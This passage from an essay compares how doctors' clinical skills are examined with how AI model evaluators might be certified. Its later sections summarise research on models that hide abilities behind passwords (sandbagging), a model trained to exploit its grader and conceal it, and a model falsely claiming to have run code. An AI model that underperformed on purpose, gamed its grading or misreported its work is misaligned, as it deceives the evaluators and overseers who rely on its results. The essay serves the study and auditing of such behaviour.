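Adding items shrinks only the last term. Even with an unlimited number of items, eight cases could not exceed 1.45 / (1.45 + 2.60/8), or about 0.82. Doubling the number of cases shrinks both terms and gives about 0.83. But adding cases is expensive, as Park and colleagues said. Just two more would have required 32 more doctors as examiners and eight more simulated patients.

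Examiners also disagree with each other. In *Ready to run the wards?*, a study of 24 medical students, examiners' checklist scores correlated at 0.83 for inserting a drip but only 0.34 for taking a patient's history. Both tasks had a checklist, so writing down what to look for was not enough to make examiners agree about history-taking. Brannick and colleagues found that scores were more reliable with more examiners per station. Using different examiners at different stations also helps, because one harsh examiner then affects only a small part of a candidate's score.

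### Checklists and the experts who skip steps

A checklist records whether a candidate took specific steps, such as asking about allergies. In a global rating, an expert judges the quality of the whole performance, or of a few broad parts of it. If expertise just meant completing more of the right steps, experienced doctors should do best on both.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors. Each interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients for 15 minutes, and an examiner scored them with both a checklist and a global rating. The practising doctors got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores. This is probably because experienced doctors notice sooner which questions matter and so ask fewer, which loses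 them marks on a checklist that gives a mark for every question.

The result became very influential even though it came from 42 people and two psychiatry stations. Twenty years later, Wood and Pugh looked for the same pattern in 27 stations used to test trainees in internal medicine. In 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training. In only one station did ratings rise while checklist scores did not. They concluded that checklists can capture growing expertise.

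Wood and Pugh's trainees were in their first to fourth years after medical school, whereas Hodges and colleagues had found the reversal among doctors in independent practice. A checklist may work well while people are still learning to be thorough, then stop working once they know what they can safely leave out. Wood and Pugh's study gives good reason to doubt that checklists generally fail, but it could not test whether they fail for experts.

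A larger review found mixed results. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees in total, that used both methods on the same simulated tasks.

| Measure | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency across stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

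Checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76. The two methods usually separated beginners from more advanced trainees about equally well, and when they differed, global ratings generally did better. Global ratings may be more consistent across stations because examiners can use the same scale at every station, while each task needs its own checklist.

The correlation is probably too high, because in 39 of the 45 studies the same person filled in both forms. An examiner who has just ticked 18 boxes out of 19 is unlikely to rate the performance as poor. Nearly all the studies also covered technical tasks such as surgery and endoscopy, where the right steps are fairly clear. Ilgen and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to thinking and communication, the skills Hodges and colleagues had tested.

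Checklists have practical advantages regardless of this dispute. They may need less training to use, and a failed candidate can see exactly what they left out. But choosing the items often takes subjective judgement, as Ilgen and colleagues point out. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* sensibly concludes that no method is best for every examination, and that the choice depends on the trainees, the skill and the resources available.

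### Marking answers when experts disagree

Many clinical decisions have no agreed answer, at least when the doctor has to make them. Script concordance tests are written tests designed for such cases. The score measures how closely a candidate's judgements match those of a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, *Script Concordance Tests*, 2008).

A question might describe a woman with chest pain and suggest that she has a blood clot in her lung. The candidate then learns that she took a long flight yesterday, and marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how much this weakens or strengthens the suggestion. Suppose that on a panel of 13 doctors, seven choose +1, four choose +2 and two choose 0. The candidate then gets a full mark for +1, 4/7 of a mark for +2, 2/7 for 0 and nothing for a negative answer. Researchers used a similar method to measure the tacit knowledge of financial auditors.

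Scores tend to rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9. But a candidate's score also depends on who is on the panel. In *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, researchers took 985 French students' answers to a 30-question test and marked the same answers against several panels. With 20 people on each panel, the students' median score was 69.1 against trainee doctors and 65.4 against experienced ones. The students seem to have thought more like people slightly ahead of them than like senior doctors, so an examining body that recruited a junior panel would make its candidates look better.

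Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalysed existing results in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* and found that a candidate who marked 0 for every question would have beaten most of the people who took the test as intended. Candidates could also raise their scores a great deal by never choosing −2 or +2. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend this way of scoring.

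Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, partly answer the concern that students can game the test by marking 0 throughout. They asked 209 students to write down the reasoning behind each answer. Where students got full credit, their reasoning agreed with the experts' 99.6% of the time, and nearly all the answers that got no credit came from faulty reasoning. This is good evidence that students who try to answer honestly get marks for the right reasons. But students can't easily mark 0 throughout if they have to explain every answer, so the study doesn't show that the ordinary test is safe from this strategy. Asking for reasons might itself be a remedy, though someone would have to read them, and a skilled doctor may not be able to give them. Lineberry and colleagues also recommended a simpler three-point scale, according to *Assessment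 methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*.

Partial credit raises a more basic difficulty. If two of 13 experts choose an unusual answer, they may have noticed something the others missed, or they may be wrong, and the scoring treats both cases alike. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion and not with any outside standard.

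### Watching doctors with real patients

Candidates know that a simulated patient isn't ill, and they may behave better for an examiner than they would on a ward. Supervisors use the mini clinical evaluation exercise to see trainees' ordinary work. A supervisor watches a trainee with a real patient, usually for 15 to 20 minutes, then rates skills such as history-taking and clinical judgement and discusses the encounter with the trainee. Trainees repeat the exercise through the year with different patients and supervisors.

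The exercise needs few extra resources, because the patient, the trainee and the supervisor are in the hospital anyway, but it is less standardised. One trainee may get a straightforward case of pneumonia and another a confused patient with five illnesses, and no formula can fully correct for this. The supervisor also has to go on working with the trainee, which makes a harsh rating awkward. A single session is weak evidence for the same reason that a single station is, so trainees need many sessions. Examiners in the study of 24 students used a related nine-point form to rate how students presented a case to colleagues. Their ratings correlated at 0.64, higher than for history-taking but lower than for inserting a drip.

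Supervisors make a different kind of judgement when they decide how much a trainee may do alone. An entrustable professional activity is a piece of work a supervisor can hand over, such as admitting a patient to hospital. The trainee may start by only watching, then do the work with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor a phone call away, and eventually without supervision. *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) presents these decisions as an extension of Miller's pyramid, and notes that workplace assessment was still largely unexplored when Miller proposed it.

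This fits tacit skill unusually well. A consultant may struggle to say whether a trainee's judgement deserves six or seven out of nine, but still has to decide whether to go home and leave the trainee in charge. The decision uses everything the consultant has noticed over several months, including whether the trainee asks for help in time, which a 15-minute station can easily miss. It also depends on how much risk the consultant will accept, and perhaps on how short of staff the ward is, so two consultants who agree completely about a trainee's ability could still decide differently.

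### Whether the scores predict practice

An examination could be reliable and still measure something that makes no difference to patients. To check for this, Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors into practice in Ontario and Quebec until 2005. Over the doctors' first two to 12 years in practice, patients filed 1,116 complaints, and regulators upheld 696 of them. About one doctor in six had at least one upheld complaint.

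The table gives the change in the rate of upheld complaints for a doctor who scored two standard deviations lower, after adjusting for sex, speciality, province and whether the doctor trained abroad.

| Score | Change in complaint rate |
|---|---|
| Clinical examination: communication | 38% higher |
| Clinical examination: gathering information | No significant change |
| Clinical examination: problem-solving | No significant change |
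| Written examination: multiple-choice questions | 25% higher |
| Written examination: clinical decisions | 51% higher |

The communication score predicted complaints even though it came from only three or four cases. A more reliable score would probably have predicted them better, because random error makes a real relationship look weaker. The score also improved on predictions from the written examination alone, so the expensive part of the process measured something the written examination missed.

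The rest of the clinical examination did much less well. Scores for gathering information and problem-solving were unrelated even to complaints about the quality of care. A written test of decisions predicted complaints at least as well as any part of the clinical examination. It focused on the points in each case where doctors tend to make mistakes that affect patients, and Tamblyn and colleagues suggested choosing clinical stations in the same way. A candidate's level in Miller's pyramid may matter less than whether the examiners chose cases that good and bad doctors handle differently.

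The scores are also much more informative about groups than about individuals. The 853 doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 236 upheld complaints, or 4.26 per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. Even if each complaint had been about a different doctor, 72% of the bottom quarter would have had none. Refusing a licence to everyone in the bottom quarter would therefore have kept out hundreds of doctors with no complaint upheld by a regulator.

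Complaints are also an imperfect measure of competence. Patients notice rudeness more easily than a missed diagnosis, which favours the communication score as a predictor of complaints. Doctors in Quebec had about half the adjusted complaint rate of doctors in Ontario, but they seem unlikely to have been twice as competent. On the other hand, the study included only doctors who obtained a licence. Most of those who never passed the examination were not in practice, so it may have prevented some harm that does not appear in the study's data.

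### The end of the American examination

COVID-19 stopped the Step 2 Clinical Skills examination in March 2020. Its sponsors gave themselves 12 to 18 months to bring back a clearly better version, but in January 2021 USMLE, which ran the examination, announced that it would not bring it back (USMLE, 2021). In a later podcast (USMLE, 2021), officials said that no single factor had decided the matter, and mentioned the pandemic, the fees, doubts about the examination's value and the need to travel to one of a few cities. They had tried to design an online version, but found it hard to supervise candidates remotely and to give everyone equal access.

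Many students were pleased that the exam ended. One told Mitchell (2021), in *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*, that medical schools already tested them adequately. Cost is a fair complaint. Al Ghaithi (2016), in *Reliability & Validity of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, put the average cost of such examinations at $353 per candidate, with estimates from $25 to $1,083. In the Canadian study, 6.7% of the doctors failed on their first attempt. At $353 per candidate, finding one such doctor would cost about $5,300, and a national examination with travel and permanent test centres would cost more.

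The sponsors did not say that the examination had failed to measure clinical skill. Boulet and colleagues had reported that it identified people with deficiencies that the other licensing examinations missed, and that many schools changed their teaching because of it. Canada also cancelled its examination after trying to move it online, and the equivalent for American osteopathic doctors stopped indefinitely, according to *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions*. Korea kept a national test. In *A nationwide survey on the curriculum and educational resources*, nearly all the medical schools surveyed had students see patients themselves during clinical training, which had previously been mostly observation.

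In the United States, individual medical schools have become solely responsible for judging whether new graduates can reason about a diagnosis, according to *Applying a validated scoring rubric to pre-clerkship medical students’ standardized patient notes*. A school knows a student it has taught for four years far better than an examiner at a test centre does, but it also has a reason to let them graduate.

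### What these examinations depend on

Medicine has a very large supply of cases. Doctors see patients with chest pain and dizziness every day, so examiners can write dozens of exam stations about common problems and sample from them. Model evaluation has fewer well-understood cases, and a practical examination of evaluators would need many of them to be reliable.

Examiners also know the answers, or can eventually find them out. The person who writes a station decides what is wrong with the simulated patient, and real patients recover, get worse or complain. Tamblyn and colleagues could compare an examination from 1993 with complaints from 2005 because regulators had kept records throughout. An evaluator who underestimates a model may never find out, and nobody keeps a comparable record of evaluators' mistakes.

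Medicine also changes slowly. Treatments improve, but the symptoms of appendicitis are much the same as when Canada began its examination, and an exam station on it can stay in use for years. An examining body can therefore still learn something about its current candidates from twelve years of follow-up. In AI, advice about how large a token budget to allow went out of date in about two years.

Finally, medicine has many doctors whom other doctors accept as examiners. The Korean consortium found 128 examiners for 439 students at five medical schools, and Canada ran its autumn examination at 16 sites. These examiners hold licences and have treated patients for years, so candidates have some reason to accept their verdicts. METR can't fill all its own posts, let alone spare a hundred people to examine newcomers. Panels of doctors can still disagree, as they did over the French students, but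 it is at least fairly clear which panel has more experience.

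## Could model evaluators be certified by a practical examination?

Security companies already sell certificates in attacking AI systems, and at least one professional association sells a certificate in auditing them. Some of the exams for these certificates test what candidates remember, while others require them to break into a system.

ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage information technology, has an AI audit exam that tests recall. Its *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Exam Candidate Guide* describes 90 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one best answer. A third of the questions cover governance and risk, and about a fifth cover auditing tools and techniques. An exam like this can test whether someone knows to keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used in the final test, but not whether they would notice a broken grader in a long transcript.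 Because each question has one best answer, the format also doesn't suit questions on which good evaluators disagree, such as when to give up on a task.

The *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) Exam Blueprint* from EC-Council, a security training company, lists 65 multiple-choice questions and only five practical ones. Hack The Box, in *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026), announced an exam with no multiple-choice questions. According to the company's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*, candidates spend seven days attacking the AI systems of a simulated company and need a commercial-grade report to pass.

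### What a hands-on hacking exam measures

The closest precedent for a practical exam in model evaluation comes from penetration testing, in which people break into computer systems with the owner's permission. OffSec runs a well-known exam for penetration testers called OSCP, and now has one for AI red-teamers. *OSCP to OSAI* (2026), published by OffSec, argues that OSCP holders already have the mindset for AI red-teaming, but the company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells them a course, with prices from $1,749.

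OffSec gives candidates 24 hours to attack a simulated company's network under supervision, and another 24 to write a report. They may use any notes and tools, and OffSec strongly encourages them to use AI. The network has ten machines, eight of which carry points. Five of those have a weakness in an AI system and are worth 15 points each. Two have ordinary weaknesses and are worth 10 each. The eighth, which all the attacks eventually lead to, is worth 5. The pass mark is 75 out of 100, so someone with only ordinary hacking skills could score at most 25.

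Candidates show their skill by using it, as in a driving test. They must report every step in enough detail for a competent reader to repeat the attack by copying and pasting, but they don't have to explain why they tried one thing before another.

The other two machines have no deliberate weakness and carry no points. OffSec includes them for realism. A candidate gains nothing by correctly concluding that one of them is secure. But a model evaluator's most important finding may be that a model can't do something, so an exam for evaluators would have to give marks for correct negative findings.

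OffSec's guide explains the scoring in detail but gives no reliability figures or evidence that people who pass go on to find more failures at work. Hack The Box calls its exam proof of skill in its announcement, but also gives no reliability figures. Both exams resemble the real job much more than a multiple-choice test does, which is a reason to expect them to work better. But medical examiners had to follow doctors for years to find out which exam scores predicted anything.

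### Models with a hidden ability

An examiner needs cases with known answers, and the password-locked models that METR suggested for checking an evaluation could provide some. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained such models to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing, then measured how much of the full ability they could recover without it. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

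Further training recovered most of it. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration was often enough, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could tell right answers from wrong ones, rewarding the right ones often worked, unless the model's first attempts were too poor to include any.

Locked models are awkward to use in an exam. If candidates may train the model, they can follow a known recipe and need little judgement. If they may only write prompts, their results depend on how firmly the examiner locked the model. Greenblatt and colleagues thought their own models were poorly suited to testing prompting skill, because they had made no special effort to protect the lock against clever prompts.

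They also warned that a real model might hide an ability for more complicated reasons than a missing password, and that the ability might be less prominent than the one they had trained into their models. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. A candidate who can unlock a model that was deliberately locked may therefore struggle to draw out an ability that a real model hides.

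### When some of the models have nothing to hide

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to a trial examination. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability unless given a password. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two. To win, they had to rate the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both and at 50% or less for each harmless model, and support every accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

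They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which they could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | First estimate | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks by imitating a smaller model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid only its hacking ability | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
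| Maple | Harmless, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. In the first stage, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release, although it was hiding the most.

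The rule for winning wastes information, since 51% and 95% on a harmless model both count as the same mistake. An examiner could use the Brier score instead, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the candidate's estimate and o is 1 if the model was hiding something and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. The team's estimates score 0.63 in the first stage and 0.45 in the second. Being able to train the models helped a good deal, but they would still have done better by answering 50% throughout. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates, which a rule demanding 90% may have encouraged. A Brier score penalises exaggeration.

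The result doesn't show that the team lacked skill. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration fully recovered both models' hidden abilities, but the team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking task, or to train Yew at all. The training also raised some harmless models' scores, so a sudden improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. If specialists fail an exam even with 240 hours, nearly everyone would fail it, so it can't separate good evaluators from average ones.

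### Finding an objective or a fault

Asking candidates to find a model's hidden objective is a different kind of test, because they have to work out what is wrong with the model as well as whether anything is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its grading and conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. Three teams discovered the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The exercise included no harmless models, so it didn't measure false alarms, and it can't be reused with anyone who has learned the answer.

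The 56 models in AuditBench would give an examiner more variety. The examiner could also use the results of Sheshadri and colleagues' automated investigator to judge how hard each case is. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. The animal welfare case would therefore reveal little about the skill of a candidate running such software, because the software nearly always solves it.

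An examiner could base another kind of question on the investigator's mistakes. One model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. A tool that reads the model's internal activity gave a strong clue by pointing to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The examiner could give candidates the same clue and ask what they would test next.

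The best exam cases would be odd behaviours that nobody planted in the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied two in public models. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress, but only after several turns of conversation. The Chinese model Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it could not run, and finding prompts that provoke this took a large automated search. Candidates can now read about both behaviours, which makes them less useful as exam cases.

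Candidates could also examine a faulty evaluation instead of a faulty model. The examiner would take a sound evaluation, add a fault or two, and hand over the tasks, transcripts and grading code. The faults could be based on real mistakes, such as a grader that rejects a correctly rounded answer, a task whose data is no longer available, or a scaffold that cuts off the instructions. Some evaluations should have no faults, so that a candidate who distrusts everything doesn't score well.

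This is much cheaper than training models, and the examiner can be surer of the answer. But an ordinary evaluation may already contain faults that nobody planted. Two teams that checked the same 50 airline tasks disagreed about nine of them, so the examiner would need to give credit for real faults that weren't on the answer sheet.

### A possible examination

An exam for people who measure what models can do might look like this:

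| Part | Cases | What the candidate does | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10, of which five hide an ability | Says whether each model is underperforming | Right or wrong, with a Brier score as a second measure |
| Tests | 10, of which five are faulty | Says whether each score is sound and names any fault | Right or wrong |
| Clues | 4 | Proposes the next experiment | Two examiners |
| Long case | 1, over three days | Gets the best performance from a model and explains when and why they stopped | Share of the known ability recovered, plus two examiners |

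The first two parts need a lot of cases because a short exam is unfair, as medical examiners discovered. Suppose a good evaluator judges 85% of cases correctly, a mediocre one 65%, and someone guessing 50%. These are their chances of passing a game like Taylor and colleagues', if they must get all five models right, and of passing a 20-case exam with a pass mark of 15:

| Candidate | Five cases, all correct | Twenty cases, at least 15 correct |
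|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 3% | 2% |
| Mediocre | 12% | 25% |
| Good | 44% | 93% |

Both exams keep out guessers, but the short one also fails more than half of the good evaluators.

Time is the main obstacle. Taylor and colleagues' team spent an average of 48 person-hours on each model. At that rate, ten models would take one candidate twelve working weeks. With two hours for each case, the first two parts would fit into a 40-hour week, but they could include only problems that someone can solve in two hours. Only the long case would test persistence, and a good evaluator could fail a single case through bad luck.

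Examiners' time might be less of a problem than in medicine. Software could mark the first two parts, because the answers are known. If the other two parts together took two examiners three hours each per candidate, 100 candidates would need 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of one person's full-time work.

Preparing the cases would take more expertise than marking them. Examiners would have to check that each model was a clear example, or they could fail a candidate who gave the right answer. Taylor and colleagues accidentally made two of their harmless models about ten percentage points worse at hacking challenges. This made it hard to rule out that the models were hiding something, so the researchers left those pairings out of the game. Kane and colleagues used only seven of the AuditBench models, chosen for how clearly each showed its planted behaviour.

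### Keeping the cases current and secret

New methods can make old exam cases easier. Kane and colleagues train a small, random share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the tendency learns it faster than one that doesn't. On Qwen3.6, training 5% of the parameters recovered 64% of the effect of full training for false claims about running code, but none for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs.

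Kane and colleagues published this method nine months after AuditBench came out, and it distinguished all seven AuditBench models they tried from the original model. They haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit, and a candidate who used it would still have to guess which behaviour to look for. Even so, an examining body would have to reset its pass mark or write new cases whenever a similar method appeared.

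A certificate would also need to expire quickly. ISACA gives people who pass its AI audit exam five years to apply for the certificate, and five years ago ChatGPT did not exist. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, lists adaptability among the features of effective certification schemes. For model evaluators, that might mean a few new cases every six months instead of a whole new exam.

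Leaks are a separate problem. The models from AuditBench and from Taylor and colleagues are public, and so are the answers, so they are useful for practice but not for a real exam. An examining body could use the same methods to produce new models with different secrets, but candidates would soon learn to recognise the methods. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the automated investigator made it write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples had contained such people. Someone who had practised on these models would know to look for such traces, but a model that had developed the same bias by accident might not have any.

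Taylor and colleagues anticipated a version of this. They gave harmless models odd habits so that the other team couldn't win just by spotting signs of tampering. This makes an exam fairer, but planted problems still differ from natural ones, so a pass would show only that someone can find the kinds of problem examiners know how to make.

### Certifying the result instead of the person

If the aim is to trust a particular score, it may be better to check that score than to certify the evaluators. After the first team reports its result, a second team could get the same budget and a payment for every percentage point it adds. A gain of two points would give readers more reason to trust the first score, while a gain of more than 40, like Palisade's on InterCode-CTF, would show that the first score was badly wrong, even if the first team was certified. This check also stays up to date because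 it uses the current model and whatever methods the second team knows.

Red teams can learn even more from working separately, because the overlap between their findings suggests how much both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 different failures, another finds 15, and ten of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it may have found about half of all the failures that exist, which would make the total

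20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Suppose two teams test the same model separately. One finds 20 failures and the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain. If only three failures were the same, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still to find. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if both teams have the same habits, since they will tend to find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones.

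A second team roughly doubles the number of evaluators needed, and evaluators are already scarce. A bounty, which is a payment to anyone who beats the score or finds a failure, could bring in people no examiner has approved. But if nobody claims it, the model may be safe, or the payment may have been too small to interest skilled people. An organiser could find out more by secretly planting one failure and seeing whether anyone reports it. Bounties are also a poor way to test for weapons knowledge, because every successful entry would be dangerous.

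Regulators could certify methods or firms instead. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* considers both. Firms are difficult to accredit because their services vary so much and few suitable standards exist. Certifying a testing process could imply that experts agree on it when they don't, and would make the process harder to update. Certification can also be slow. A comparable scheme for computer security takes six months to a year on average, and by then the model to be tested may have a successor.

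*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving each audit a level of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out serious deception. Audit findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. The paper also proposes certifying auditors in tiers, with endorsements for specialities, so it treats checks on people and on results as complementary.

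Supervised entrustment, which hospitals use for trainee doctors, would suit the parts of the job that don't fit into an exam. A new evaluator might start by reading transcripts beside a colleague, then run tests that the colleague checks, and later decide alone when to stop. The supervisor would see how the newcomer handles dozens of stubborn failures over several months, rather than just one long case. According to the UK government, British assurance firms train their auditors mostly in-house, partly because outside courses have little practical use. But an outsider can't easily tell a careful supervisor from a lenient one, and a firm short of staff has a reason to be lenient.

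### Who benefits if the skill can't be examined

In a 1970 study of French teaching hospitals, the sociologists Jamous and Peloille divided professional work into a part that people can master and pass on as rules, and an indeterminate part that they attribute to the practitioner's talents. They argued that members of a profession have an interest in emphasising the indeterminate part. If nobody can write the skill down, outsiders can neither learn it without the profession's help nor check whether its members have it, and established practitioners decide who joins.

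Model evaluators could benefit in the same way. If companies and governments believe that only a few people have the feel for elicitation, those people can charge more and face fewer questions about their methods. METR and the AI Security Institute have published guidelines, software and some of their own doubts, which suggests that keeping newcomers out is not their main aim. But evaluators who sincerely believe their skill can't be written down can still benefit when others believe it too.

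Certification requirements can also keep out skilled evaluators. ISACA's AI audit exam is open only to people who already hold one of a list of auditing and accounting qualifications. A researcher with years of experience eliciting model capabilities would be ineligible without one, even though an accountant who had never read a model transcript could be eligible. The exam may suit the governance audits that many ISACA members do, but a law requiring it for every AI evaluation would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

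Britain has not decided how formal to make the AI assurance profession. In June 2026 the government announced a consortium led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a registration process among the tasks for the first year. It leaves open whether to certify people or register them. techUK, a technology trade association that advises the consortium, calls this work the building blocks of a future certification scheme in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

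A bad certificate could be worse than none, because people would stop checking. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage worries about auditors producing huge numbers of low-grade audits to meet deadlines and make a profit. He favours a body like the one that oversees American financial auditors, with the power to fine AI auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Unlike an entrance exam, such a body could act on mistakes discovered after an auditor had qualified.

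Even the 20-case exam sketched above would pass many mediocre evaluators. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are good and 70 are mediocre. About 28 of the good applicants and 17 of the mediocre ones would pass, so about 38% of certificate-holders would be mediocre. Raising the pass mark from 15 to 17 would cut that to about 14%, but would fail 35% of the good applicants. The exam would still be useful for choosing whom to train or hire, but an evaluator's certificate would be a poor reason to accept a model's low score on a weapons-capability test without asking a second team to try.

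An exam could also test the claim that the skill cannot be written down. Experienced evaluators and newcomers who had studied the published guidance could take it under the same conditions. If the newcomers did just as well, the experienced evaluators would have a weaker case for special status, at least in the work the exam covers. If experience made a difference only in the long case, an examining body could certify people to check tests for faults and leave supervisors and second teams to decide when to stop.
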